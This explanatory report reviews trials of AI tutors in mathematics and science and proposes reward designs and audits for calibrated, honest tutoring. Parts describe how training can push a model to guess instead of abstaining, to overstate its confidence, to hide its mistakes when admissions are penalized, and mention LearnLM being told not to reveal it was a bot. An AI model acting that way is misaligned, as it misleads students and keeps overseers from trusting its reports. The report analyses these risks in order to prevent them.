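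A reader commenting on No More Marking's article about the trial objected that Google had really tested human tutoring with AI assistance. Supervisors reviewed LearnLM's messages, but no one reviewed the human tutors' own. The criticism is fair, because no students used LearnLM without a supervisor, so the trial can't show how well it would have done alone. The researchers also didn't report how many errors the human tutors made. The comparison may also be unfair to LearnLM, because several tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from it and may have used them in their own sessions.

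Other trials have also combined AI with human judgment. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors, or no help. A person had to check ChatGPT's hints first. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned clearly more than the group with no help, but the two kinds of hint did not clearly differ. In a trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI made suggestions to human tutors during lessons. These tutors' students were more likely to master the material, especially when the tutor had a low rating to begin with.

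Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a tradeoff between the cost of human review and the personal connection that human tutors provide. Most of the supervisors in the LearnLM trial said LearnLM's most useful feature was letting them help several students at once. The trial wasn't designed to measure how many students each supervisor could handle, so it can't show how much a school would save.

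### When the tutor gives away the answer

Students can do much better work with an AI tutor and still learn less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested two tutors built on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, then students practiced problems and took an exam on similar ones without any help. For the practice, some classes had only their textbook and notes, some had a plain chatbot, and some had a version with guardrails.

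The guarded version's instructions included correct solutions, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to those mistakes. They also required the model to give hints and never the full solution. The plain chatbot was given the problem the student was working on but not its solution.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, who had only books, and students with the guarded version scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group. That was about 5 points below the textbook group's average of 32 out of 100, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Students who had used the guarded version did about as well as the textbook group.

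The plain chatbot was also often wrong. For an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Only 51% of its answers were right, while 42% used a wrong method and 8% had arithmetic errors.

Bastani and colleagues checked whether those wrong answers explained the poor exam results. If students had learned wrong methods from the chatbot, they should have done worst on the exam problems that matched the practice problems it most often got wrong. The researchers found no sign of this for errors of method, though there was weak evidence of a small effect for arithmetic slips. During practice, both kinds of error lowered students' scores by similar amounts, even though students should find arithmetic slips easier to catch. The researchers concluded that students were simply copying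 the chatbot's answers.

A student who copies a method without reading it doesn't learn it, whether the method is right or wrong. So a more accurate chatbot would probably not have prevented the harm. Today's models would get nearly all of these problems right, which makes copying an even more reliable way to finish the homework.

Students who used the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less than the textbook group, and those who used the guarded version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

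### Making students correct their own mistakes

The guarded tutor prevented the harm but didn't help students learn more than a textbook would. Later experiments have tested ways to help students learn more right after a mistake.

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, 400 US adults who had failed a screening question practiced turning descriptions of fences into equations. For example, a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate gives 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. After each attempt, participants saw the correct equation, read a general explanation of it, read an explanation that also covered their own error, or chatted with a tutor. The tutor, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the correct equation and asked questions to lead people to it.

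People corrected 64% of their errors while chatting with the tutor. On test questions like the ones they had practiced, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations. The researchers had predicted that the tutor wouldn't help. Some of the gain may come from the extra time the chats took, but the researchers couldn't check this because no group spent that time on more problems instead.

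These adults had to talk to the tutor after every attempt, but students usually don't. The same paper describes a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Nearly every student tried it, but the typical student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, no more than with Khan Academy's ordinary exercises without AI. In a review of 36 studies, human tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.32 standard deviations.

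One remedy is to give students a reason to seek help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, who used a mathematics practice platform for one class period. Half the students had an AI tutor that guided them through their mistakes. The other half had the same videos and problems, but saw a worked solution after a mistake. The researchers also required some students, chosen at random, to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

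Under this rule, students who only copied an answer would still be stuck on the next question. Among students without AI, the rule raised the share who got three in a row by 29 percentage points but did not improve their scores on a test a week later. Among students who faced the rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three points higher than those without it on the question matching their first exercise. That result was only marginally significant, but three points is not trivial for one lesson, since students without AI or the rule were only about four points more likely to get such a question right if they had practiced the topic.

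The AI tutor also slowed students down. They finished fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right.

### Tutors for studying and for whole courses

Students sometimes use a tutor well without a rule that makes them do so. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. Some also had an AI tutor, which looked up relevant passages in the course material before it answered. These students scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on average than those with the text alone.

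Students seem to have learned more when they could use the tutor from the start than when they had to read for ten minutes first, though the difference could be due to chance (p = .066). The researchers had expected the group that waited to learn most. Students with immediate access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the text-only group, while those who had to wait did not clearly improve. After the wait, they sent a burst of long questions, whereas the others worked the tutor into their reading gradually.

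The main trial in science took place at Harvard in fall 2023, when Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with active physics classes. KQED reports that students studied surface tension and fluid flow, one in class and the other in their dorm rooms with the tutor, in random order. They took short tests before and after each lesson, and learned a lot more with the AI tutor on both topics. They also felt more engaged.

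The comparison was demanding because students in Deslauriers's experiment had learned more from active physics classes than from lectures. The researchers had given the tutor correct solutions to keep it from inventing answers. But the trial covered only two lessons, with tests right afterwards, so it doesn't show what students remembered later or how they would have used the tutor over a whole course.

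A much larger trial at the University of Maryland did cover a whole semester, and its results were bad. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates in fall 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 15 of 30 instructors, chosen at random, added the tutor to their courses. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on material the instructors selected. They could also choose whether it explained things directly or acted more like a tutor.

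Students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in sections of the same course without it, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Their recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions, quizzes and assignments, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The drop in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents didn't go to college, as for other students.

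About 74% of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Users were more likely than nonusers in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions.

These numbers are uncertain because the trial had only 30 instructors, so a few strict graders could make a real difference, and because instructors knew whether their own class had the tutor. Across all courses, the drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and only marginally significant. Some of the lost activity may be harmless, because students could ask the tutor about a deadline instead of opening the course page. Students in the other sections could presumably still use public chatbots, so the trial measured the effect of adding an official tutor to a course rather than of having any AI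 at all.

Liu also studied Goblins, a mathematics tutor used by about 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a state test than similar students who used it less. But students were not assigned at random, so those who practiced more may have scored higher because they were keener on mathematics.

### Why the results differ

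| Trial | Students and subject | AI tutor compared with | Main result | Protection against errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 165 UK students, mathematics | Human tutors; fixed hints | 93.0% of mistakes corrected, against 91.2% and 65.4% | Had answers; humans checked every message; 5 errors in 3,617 drafts |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Nearly 1,000 Turkish students across all groups, mathematics | Textbook and notes | Exam scores 17% lower | None; right 51% of the time |
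| Bastani and colleagues, guarded version | Same trial | Textbook and notes | No clear difference on the exam | Had solutions and common mistakes |
| *Turning Errors into Successes* | 400 US adults, algebra | Written explanations | 0.24 SD higher | Had the correct equation |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Over 6,000 US students, mathematics | Same platform without AI | About 3 points higher on one question a week later, if students had to get three in a row right | Guided students through set problems |
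| Fischer and colleagues | 334 students in Berlin, economics | Textbook alone | 0.23 SD higher | Looked up the course text |
| Harvard physics trial | 194 US undergraduates, physics | Active classes | Learned more in both lessons | Had correct solutions |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 US undergraduates, many subjects | Same courses without the tutor | Grades 0.37 SD lower | Looked up course materials |

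The results in the table aren't directly comparable, because the studies compared the tutors with different alternatives. LearnLM beat fixed hints by 28 percentage points on the retried question but human tutors by only 2. A company could therefore make its tutor look much better by comparing it only with hints.

A tutor's effect also depends on what students stop doing when they get it. Students in Berlin had a fixed time to study, the text on the screen beside the chat, and no homework that the tutor could do for them. Students in Turkey could have the chatbot do the practice that was supposed to prepare them for the exam. In Maryland, the tutor seems to have replaced some of the students' discussions and quizzes.

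Potkalitsky argues in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* that the strongest trials show the effects of a whole arrangement that includes AI, careful guidance, extra time, help from teachers and a close match between practice and test. That match may explain a good deal of the difference in results. The adults who practiced fence equations took a test with similar questions minutes later, while the students who used Khanmigo took standardized tests covering a whole year's work.

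Required effort helps explain why the guarded chatbot did better than the plain one, but making a tutor harder to use doesn't necessarily make students think. The ten-minute wait in Berlin made the tutor harder to use, with little sign that students thought more as a result.

It's hard to tell how much accuracy contributed, because LearnLM, the guarded chatbot and the fence tutor all had both the right answers and instructions not to give them away. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing four versions of one tutor, with and without solutions to work from, and with and without permission to reveal answers. The evidence from Turkey suggests that permission to reveal answers would matter more for students who only want to finish their homework. Accuracy may matter more for students who read the explanations, as many apparently did in Li's planted-error experiment.

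### How far the results apply to science

Most of these trials tested mathematics, where a tutor's designers can often supply everything it needs. Each question on Eedi has one right answer and three wrong ones, each of which corresponds to a common misconception. Before a conversation began, the platform could therefore give LearnLM the student's probable misconception. The researchers say their results are limited evidence about more interpretive subjects, such as history and literature.

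Much of school science is closer to mathematics than to history. A problem about a falling ball, for example, has a definite answer. Researchers have also cataloged common misconceptions about force, so a science tutor could use questions built like Eedi's. The Harvard trial suggests that a tutor given correct solutions can teach physics well. *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving* (Wang, Arens and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry tutor that helps students plan how to solve a problem without giving them the solution.

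The approach works less well when students ask for explanations. If a student asks why a watery film forms on ice, designers can't give the tutor the correct answer because physicists don't have one yet. Designers can give it an accurate account of the dispute, but none of these trials tested whether a tutor can teach from such an account.

A tutor that looks things up will also tend to repeat its textbook's mistakes, and human supervisors could miss them. A supervisor can confirm in seconds that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 3, but one who learned from the same textbook may approve a wrong explanation of ice. A science version of the LearnLM trial would therefore need physicists to check a sample of the approved messages as well as the edited ones.

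### The missing experiment on doubt

These trials randomized which students got an AI tutor, when they could use it, whether it gave away answers and what students had to do before moving on. None randomized whether the tutor said "I'm not sure". The experiments on hedges and reminders did vary this, but they mostly used short tasks, so they can't show how students would respond over a semester.

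LearnLM would have been poorly suited to a test of whether a tutor is honest about its limits. Its instructions were not to let students know that it was a bot, and one of its sample replies was a reminder to rude students that they were speaking to a real person. Students had agreed to take part knowing that their tutors might use AI, and a real person approved every message. But students couldn't tell which sessions involved AI, so they couldn't be more careful in those.

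The plain chatbot in Turkey would have been better for testing hedging, because it was wrong about half the time. If it had said "I may have this wrong, so try it yourself first" whenever it was likely to be wrong, some students might have gone back to their notes and learned the method. Others might have copied the answer anyway, or asked again until the chatbot sounded sure. Nobody knows which would have been more common.

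With an accurate tutor, the effect of hedging on test scores would be hard to detect. A simple trial needs about 270 students in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If the effect were only 0.05 standard deviations, which seems plausible when the tutor is rarely wrong, the trial would need about 6,300 students in each group, and more if whole classes got the same version.

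Researchers could get an answer from fewer students by focusing on the moments when hedges matter. They could give three groups the same tutor with the same occasional errors. The tutor would never hedge with the first group, would hedge every answer with the second, and would hedge only its low-confidence answers with the third. The researchers would record whether students checked each low-confidence answer, then test them a few weeks later, without the tutor, on topics it had got wrong and topics it had got right. Afterwards they would have to correct any misconceptions the study had caused, as Kulgemeyer and Wittwer did with the future teachers in their study.

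## How a model could be trained to teach with calibrated confidence

To hedge only its doubtful answers, an AI tutor needs a measure of confidence that drops when it is likely to be wrong. Most training doesn't reward accurate confidence. Developers can change the scoring to reward a model most for stating its actual chance of being right, but they also have to train it to express that chance in words and to teach well without sounding surer than it is.

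### Why ordinary grading teaches guessing

Most tests of AI models score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, declining to answer is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined (including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions) gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the tenth, an AI judge grades answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains an invented fact.

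Suppose two physics tutors each know the answers to 80 out of 100 questions. On the remaining 20, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 5 right. The guesser scores 85 and the honest tutor 80, so a developer who picks the version with the higher score will pick the one that gave students 15 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which would match a target of about 67%.) A model that is exactly 75% sure would then average 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, the same as for "I don't know", so it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. With this penalty, the guesser's score falls to 85 − 45 = 40, while the honest tutor still gets 80.

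India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties. Stating the target lets one model adapt to different situations. A school could tell its tutor to answer beginners only when it is at least 95% sure, and advanced students when it is at least 70% sure.

Giving the tutor a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing useful. Human raters can strengthen that incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so preference training can reward a model more for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting ignorance.

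### A reward for honest confidence

A confidence target sets when a tutor should answer but not how sure it should sound. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to give a confidence figure with each answer, and scored the answer and the figure together. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

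Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The first term adds points for a right answer, and the second, known as the Brier score, deducts points for the gap between the stated confidence and the result.

Now let *p* be the true chance that the answer is right. The model earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p*, and −*q*² the rest of the time. Its average reward is

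*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model can't do better than *p*², which it gets only by stating *q* = *p*. The table shows this for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
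| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns an average reward of 0.36 for stating 60% confidence and 0.20 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating reduces its reward by almost half. The model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns only 0.09 on average, even when the model states its confidence accurately.

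The first term, which rewards correct answers, is essential. If developers rewarded calibration alone, a model could give an answer it knew was wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas an answer given with an honest 60% confidence would lose an average of 0.24. Some other scoring rules have this flaw even with the first term included. Under the common logarithmic rule, the honest 60% answer loses an average of 0.67 for its uncertainty, more than the average of 0.60 it earns for correctness, so the model would still do better by being deliberately wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that this problem does not arise with their reward, or with others whose penalty for uncertainty has a suitable limit.

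### What the reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. They compared their reward with the ordinary one, which is given only for correct answers. They also tested the models on six other question sets covering general knowledge, mathematics and science.

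| | Before training | Ordinary reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the trained task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on the trained task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on the other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on the other tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the new reward cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it improved calibration, whereas the ordinary reward made it worse, but the gap was still 21 points. A tutor trained this way could say it was 80% sure of answers that were right only about 60% of the time, so developers should train it on the subjects it will teach.

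The model's confidence also remained a poor guide to which of its answers were right. With the ordinary reward, a randomly chosen right answer had a 50% chance of having higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is no better than guessing. The new reward raised that chance to 69% on the trained task. In the simulation by Yona's team, a model that scored 71% on this measure had to withhold about half its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%.

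Asking the model to analyze its uncertainty improved calibration much less than changing the reward did. When the ordinary model did this analysis before giving a confidence figure, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Its confidence could also be inconsistent. When the researchers repeatedly asked the model the same question from an unfamiliar test, its confidence in answers that couldn't all be right often added up to more than 100%. A tutor with this problem might tell one student it was 70% sure that friction was the main cause of slippery ice, and another that it was 60% sure friction wasn't.

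Calibration may be easier in school subjects. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models, all now old, on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, more than a third of them in natural science. When models reported the least uncertainty, their answers were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as reported uncertainty rose. The exams were already public, though, so the models may have seen some of the answers during training.

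### Turning a number into a sentence

A tutor also needs to express its confidence in words, because a numerical score attached to every sentence would be tiresome to learn from. Tao and colleagues trained a small model to do this. They had it answer each question ten times, assigned one of five confidence levels based on how much its answers agreed, and trained it on sentences that expressed that level. The calibration error of its wording fell from 0.44 to 0.28 on one set of factual questions, but only from 0.78 to 0.76 on a much harder set.

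MetaFaith, the prompting method mentioned earlier, requires no training. One model writes instructions for another that describe it as good at sensing its own confidence and include examples of hedges. Liu and colleagues scored how well a model's wording matched its internal confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0.5 is no better than choosing a level of certainty at random. On obscure factual questions, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 when told to hedge and 0.75 with MetaFaith. Most of the gain came from the examples of hedges, which raised the score to about 0.69 without the description of self-awareness. In 83% of comparisons, people preferred answers produced with MetaFaith to those produced with a simple instruction to hedge.

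*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, describes training models to attach a confidence figure to every sentence. The training rewarded figures that matched the model's internal confidence, with smaller rewards for accuracy, calibration and format.

In a new step, the model also predicted what share of its confidence figures would match. Suppose 8 of the 10 figures in an answer match, so the true share is 0.8. If the model predicted 0.7, it gets a self-assessment score of 1 − (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.99. If it predicted 0.2, it gets 0.64. When an answer's figures match better than average, training multiplies the answer's advantage on that part of the reward by one plus this score, here 1.99 or 1.64. The model therefore learns most from answers whose figures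 matched well and for which it predicted the share of matches accurately.

| How well stated confidence matched internal confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Same rewards, without the second judgment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the second judgment | 0.84 | 0.83 |

These scores are averages over ten sets of questions, measured on a revised version of the earlier scale. Both small models scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61), even though those much larger models had MetaFaith prompts. The second judgment helped Qwen a lot but Llama only a little, so other models may not gain as much.

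A separate model then rewrites the answer, replacing the confidence figures with hedges that suit the audience. A tutor could therefore express 60% confidence differently to a 12-year-old and an undergraduate without being retrained.

Faithfulness can improve while calibration gets worse. The second judgment made Llama's stated confidence match its internal confidence more closely, but its internal confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were right (a Brier score of 0.26 instead of 0.20, where lower is better). A science tutor therefore needs a reward for stated confidence that matches the facts, as well as one for stated confidence that matches its internal confidence.

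### Doubt in long answers

A tutor's explanation may contain ten claims, only two of which are doubtful. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models flag the doubtful ones. They wrote about 4,000 questions asking for a paragraph that covers specified points, such as a film's director and running time. Others covered people, companies, diseases and objects in space. They also asked the model about each point separately five times, and counted the point as unknown to the model if it never answered correctly.

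Researchers tested ten models, all now old, and told each to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. In long answers, none flagged more than 6% of the points it didn't know.

After training on long answers, Llama 3 8B flagged 40.7% of the points outside its knowledge, up from 1.1%, but correctly stated only 57.6% of the points within its knowledge, down from 81.6%. About 62 in every 100 points were within its knowledge, so for every 100 points, the training led it to flag about 15 more unknown points and correctly state about 15 fewer known ones.

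Some of that loss may be harmless, because a point counted as known if the model got it right even once in five tries, and a model that is right one time in five ought to hedge. Training on a mixture of long and short answers gave a better balance, with the model flagging 34.2% of unknown points and stating 65.7% of known points correctly. Training on short answers alone raised the share of unknown points flagged in long answers to just 13.4%. A developer who wants a tutor to hedge well in explanations therefore has to train it on explanations as well as quiz questions.

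### Training a model to teach

Developers also have to train a tutor to teach, because a general assistant tends to give students the answer. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Google trained LearnLM, the tutor in the UK trial, on people's preferences between replies, so that it would follow teaching instructions throughout a conversation. This method requires a lot of work from expert evaluators. TutorRL, a small open model, instead practiced on simulated students. It earned points when a student went on to solve the problem and when AI judges approved of its teaching. If only the students' success had counted, it could have earned points by giving the answer away.

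Petukhova and colleagues trained models to respond to students' mistakes in mathematics. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to each mistake, and GPT-4.1 then made worse versions, for example by adding a factual error, missing the student's misconception or revealing the answer. Their models first learned to imitate the good replies and then to prefer them to the worse ones. In the main versions, the models also received the correct solution and an indication of whether the student's work was right.

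The best version of the Qwen model gave factually correct replies 70.1% of the time, up from 13.7% before training. GPT-5, which also did the fact-checking, scored 96.2%. But when ten people compared the two models' replies in 35 conversations, they preferred the small Qwen model's reply 54.3% of the time. Their most common objections to GPT-5 were that it gave away the answer and did less to guide the student's reasoning. The sample was too small to show that people really preferred the Qwen model, and nobody tested whether students learned more from it.

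Preference training had a worse effect on GPT-4.1 nano, reducing the share of factually correct replies from 84.4% after imitation to 66.7%. Most of the drop came from replies to students whose work was right, where the share fell from 92.5% to 63.2%. A likely reason is that every preference pair involved a student who had made a mistake, so the model may have learned to look for one even when there was none.

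A small AI judge nevertheless gave this less accurate version the best overall teaching scores of any model in the study. The judges scored only replies that had passed the fact-check, so the version's failures didn't lower its scores. GPT-5, the second judge, rated the teaching as worse after preference training, but the small judge's rankings agreed slightly better with people's choices than GPT-5's did.

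### Whether teaching and honesty conflict

A tutor can be honest without telling students everything it knows. Developers can reward a model for withholding an answer openly, as in "Try it first, then I'll show you", and penalize it for pretending not to know the answer, which is dishonest.

The conflict is harder to avoid when the people or models judging the teaching give higher scores to confident replies. Suppose a developer adds a teaching score to the calibration reward, and the judge gives up to 0.4 extra points in proportion to the stated confidence, *q*. The average reward becomes 2*pq* − *q*² + 0.4*q*, which is highest at *q* = *p* + 0.2. Training would then teach a tutor that is 60% sure to say it is 80% sure. One remedy is to remove the hedges from a reply before the judge scores the teaching.

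A tutor can also avoid errors by never making a claim. SocraticLM, an earlier tutoring model, gave factually correct replies about half the time, which Petukhova and colleagues attribute partly to its tendency to ask general questions instead of addressing the student's mistake. "What do you think happens next?" can't be false, but it doesn't help a student who believes that a moving puck needs a force to keep moving. A model trained with honesty rewards therefore also needs a reward for teaching, or it may learn to avoid errors without helping the student.

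Factual accuracy and teaching quality can improve together. Petukhova's team noticed that their Qwen model often copied the wrong number from the problem or the student's work. They added 20,000 training pairs in which the worse reply contained an altered number, and the share of factually correct replies rose by ten percentage points. The resulting model still outscored SocraticLM and TutorRL on most of the teaching measures that GPT-5 scored.

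### The danger of penalizing admissions

If training deducts points whenever a tutor admits a mistake, the tutor may learn to hide its mistakes instead of making fewer, because it can avoid the penalty by keeping quiet.

Suppose a model loses 1 point when a grader catches a wrong answer, and graders catch 30% of wrong answers. A model that stays silent about a mistake then loses an average of 0.3 points. If it loses the full point for admitting the mistake, training will favor silence.

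If the tutor loses only 0.2 points for admitting a mistake, it scores higher by admitting the mistake than by staying silent, and higher still by not making it. The developer shouldn't give a bonus for admissions, because the tutor could then earn points by making mistakes in order to correct them. Catching more errors also helps, because it raises the expected penalty for staying silent.

Developers could create the same problem unintentionally. A reviewer may mark down any reply containing "I was wrong", or a school may compare two tutors by counting how often each corrects itself. Both methods would give a better score to a tutor that never admits its errors.

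### A reward for a science tutor

A developer could combine these ideas into a reward with five parts.

| What it rewards | How to score it | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and confidence | *c* − (*q* − *c*)² for each point the answer should cover | The list of points contains an error or is out of date |
| Wording | Compare the tutor's confidence with how sure students think it sounds | Students of different ages read the same hedge differently |
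| Teaching | Students' results on new problems, days later and without the tutor | The tutor drills students for that kind of test |
| Response to objections | Use some students who are right and some who are wrong | The tutor learns to recognize artificial students |
| Admitting mistakes | Reduce the penalty for an error but don't cancel it | The tutor admits only trivial mistakes |

For the question about slippery ice, physicists could list three points: a thin watery film makes ice slippery, a skater's weight alone isn't enough to explain the slipperiness, and physicists disagree about why the film forms. A tutor that made all three points with 95% confidence would score about 3. A tutor that was 95% sure of the film and 90% sure that the skater's weight melts the ice, but left out the dispute, would score about 1.0 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.2.

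A fixed list prevents the tutor from earning points for safe but irrelevant claims, such as that ice is cold. The list can also cover the dispute over friction. Nobody can yet score the claim that friction is the main cause, but physicists can confirm that the question is open. The tutor earns points for reporting the disagreement, and its guess about friction doesn't affect the score.

The scores for accuracy and teaching need careful weighting. A tutor might warmly agree that the skater's weight melts the ice, then ask an excellent follow-up question. It loses 1 point for a confident error, but a judge gives its teaching 0.9 out of 1. A plain, correct reply earns 1 point for accuracy and 0.4 for teaching. If teaching counts five times as much as accuracy, the wrong reply scores 3.5 and the correct one 3.0. Counting the teaching score only when the facts are right would prevent this. It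 also wouldn't encourage the tutor to overstate its confidence, provided the teaching score doesn't depend on how sure the tutor sounds.

That rule could still make the tutor too cautious, because it would lose all its credit for teaching if it got one detail wrong. It might give short, safe explanations instead of the ones a confused student needs. The developer could reduce this risk by withholding teaching credit only for errors that matter to the lesson, but someone would have to decide which errors those are.

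Teaching is the hardest part to measure. Reinforcement learning requires scores for thousands of replies, and real students can't take a test a week after each one. Developers would have to use simulated students for most of the training and occasionally check the results with real ones. But a language model playing a beginner has already learned that a puck needs no force to keep moving, so its progress may poorly predict how much a real beginner would learn.

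## How a tutor's honesty could be audited

Training rewards can go wrong without the developer noticing, so an outside auditor should check a tutor before students use it and again whenever the underlying model changes. The audit has to cover what the tutor says about its own doubts and mistakes, as well as how much science it gets right.

| What to measure | How to measure it | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
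| Accuracy | Experts mark each claim true, false or disputed | The tutor teaches disputed claims as settled |
| Calibration | Compare how sure the wording sounds with how often the claims are true | "Almost certain" claims are true only 80% of the time |
| Useful hedging | Compare error rates for hedged and plain claims | The two rates are about the same |
| Response to pressure | Simulated students object, some rightly and some wrongly | The tutor treats both kinds of student alike |
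| Retraction | Show the tutor a real mistake, then a false report of one | It withdraws its claim both times, or neither |
| Students' self-knowledge | Compare predicted and actual scores on a later test without the tutor | Students expect far higher scores than they get |

### Checking claims one at a time

An auditor would draw explanations at random from the tutor's records and split each one into claims. For example, "A thin watery film makes ice slippery, and friction probably melts it" contains two claims. Physicists would mark the first true and the second disputed. They should see the claims without the hedges, because a "probably" might make them more lenient. Students of the age the tutor teaches would rate how sure each original sentence sounds.

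Measuring a tutor's calibration requires a large sample of its claims. If 70 out of 100 claims it marked "probably" are true, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Reducing that to three points takes about 900 claims.

Hedged claims may be rare, so the auditor should sample them at a higher rate than plain ones. Suppose a tutor hedges 5% of its claims. The auditor checks 400 hedged claims and finds 80 wrong (20%), then checks 400 plain claims and finds 8 wrong (2%). Hedged claims are wrong ten times as often, so a student has good reason to check them. The tutor's overall error rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%. Pooling the two samples would give 11%, which is too high because half the pooled claims are hedged.

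The audit also needs questions without agreed answers. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), who study language teaching, point out in *Ceci n'est pas une explication* that people who prepare data for training or testing AI often remove ambiguous examples. A test built that way can't show whether a tutor admits that a question is open. They also ask how an evaluator could tell appropriate doubt from evasiveness, but have no answer yet. For scientific disputes, experts could list what a good answer should include. "Scientists have different views about ice" would fail because it doesn't tell the student what the scientists disagree about.

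### Testing objections and retractions

Kasneci and Kasneci's test is a good starting point for measuring how a tutor handles pressure. Two tutors in it gave way to students' objections about 14% of the time. An auditor should add students whose objections are right, and count a tutor as giving way only if its first reply was correct.

To test whether the tutor retracts its errors, the auditor could insert a false statement into the tutor's earlier messages in a conversation. For example, the tutor appears to have said that water is densest at 0°C, and the student then quotes a data table that gives about 4°C. A full retraction would name the false claim, correct it and revisit any work the tutor had marked based on it. In a matching set of conversations, the tutor's earlier claim is right and the student has misread the table.

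Suppose an auditor runs 100 conversations in which the tutor's claim is false and 100 in which it is true. Tutor A withdraws 95 of the false claims and 60 of the true ones. Tutor B withdraws 85 of the false claims and 5 of the true ones. A would score higher in an audit that used only false claims, but 94% of B's retractions are justified, compared with 61% of A's, so a retraction by B gives a student much better evidence that the claim was false.

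Inserted mistakes may make the test too easy, because a model might readily reject a sentence it would never have written. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with errors that experts have found in the tutor's real answers.

### Measuring what students think they know

At the end of a lesson, the auditor would ask students to predict their scores on a test of new problems, which they will take without the tutor a week or more later. A group that learned from a textbook should also predict their scores, since students can misjudge their learning however they are taught.

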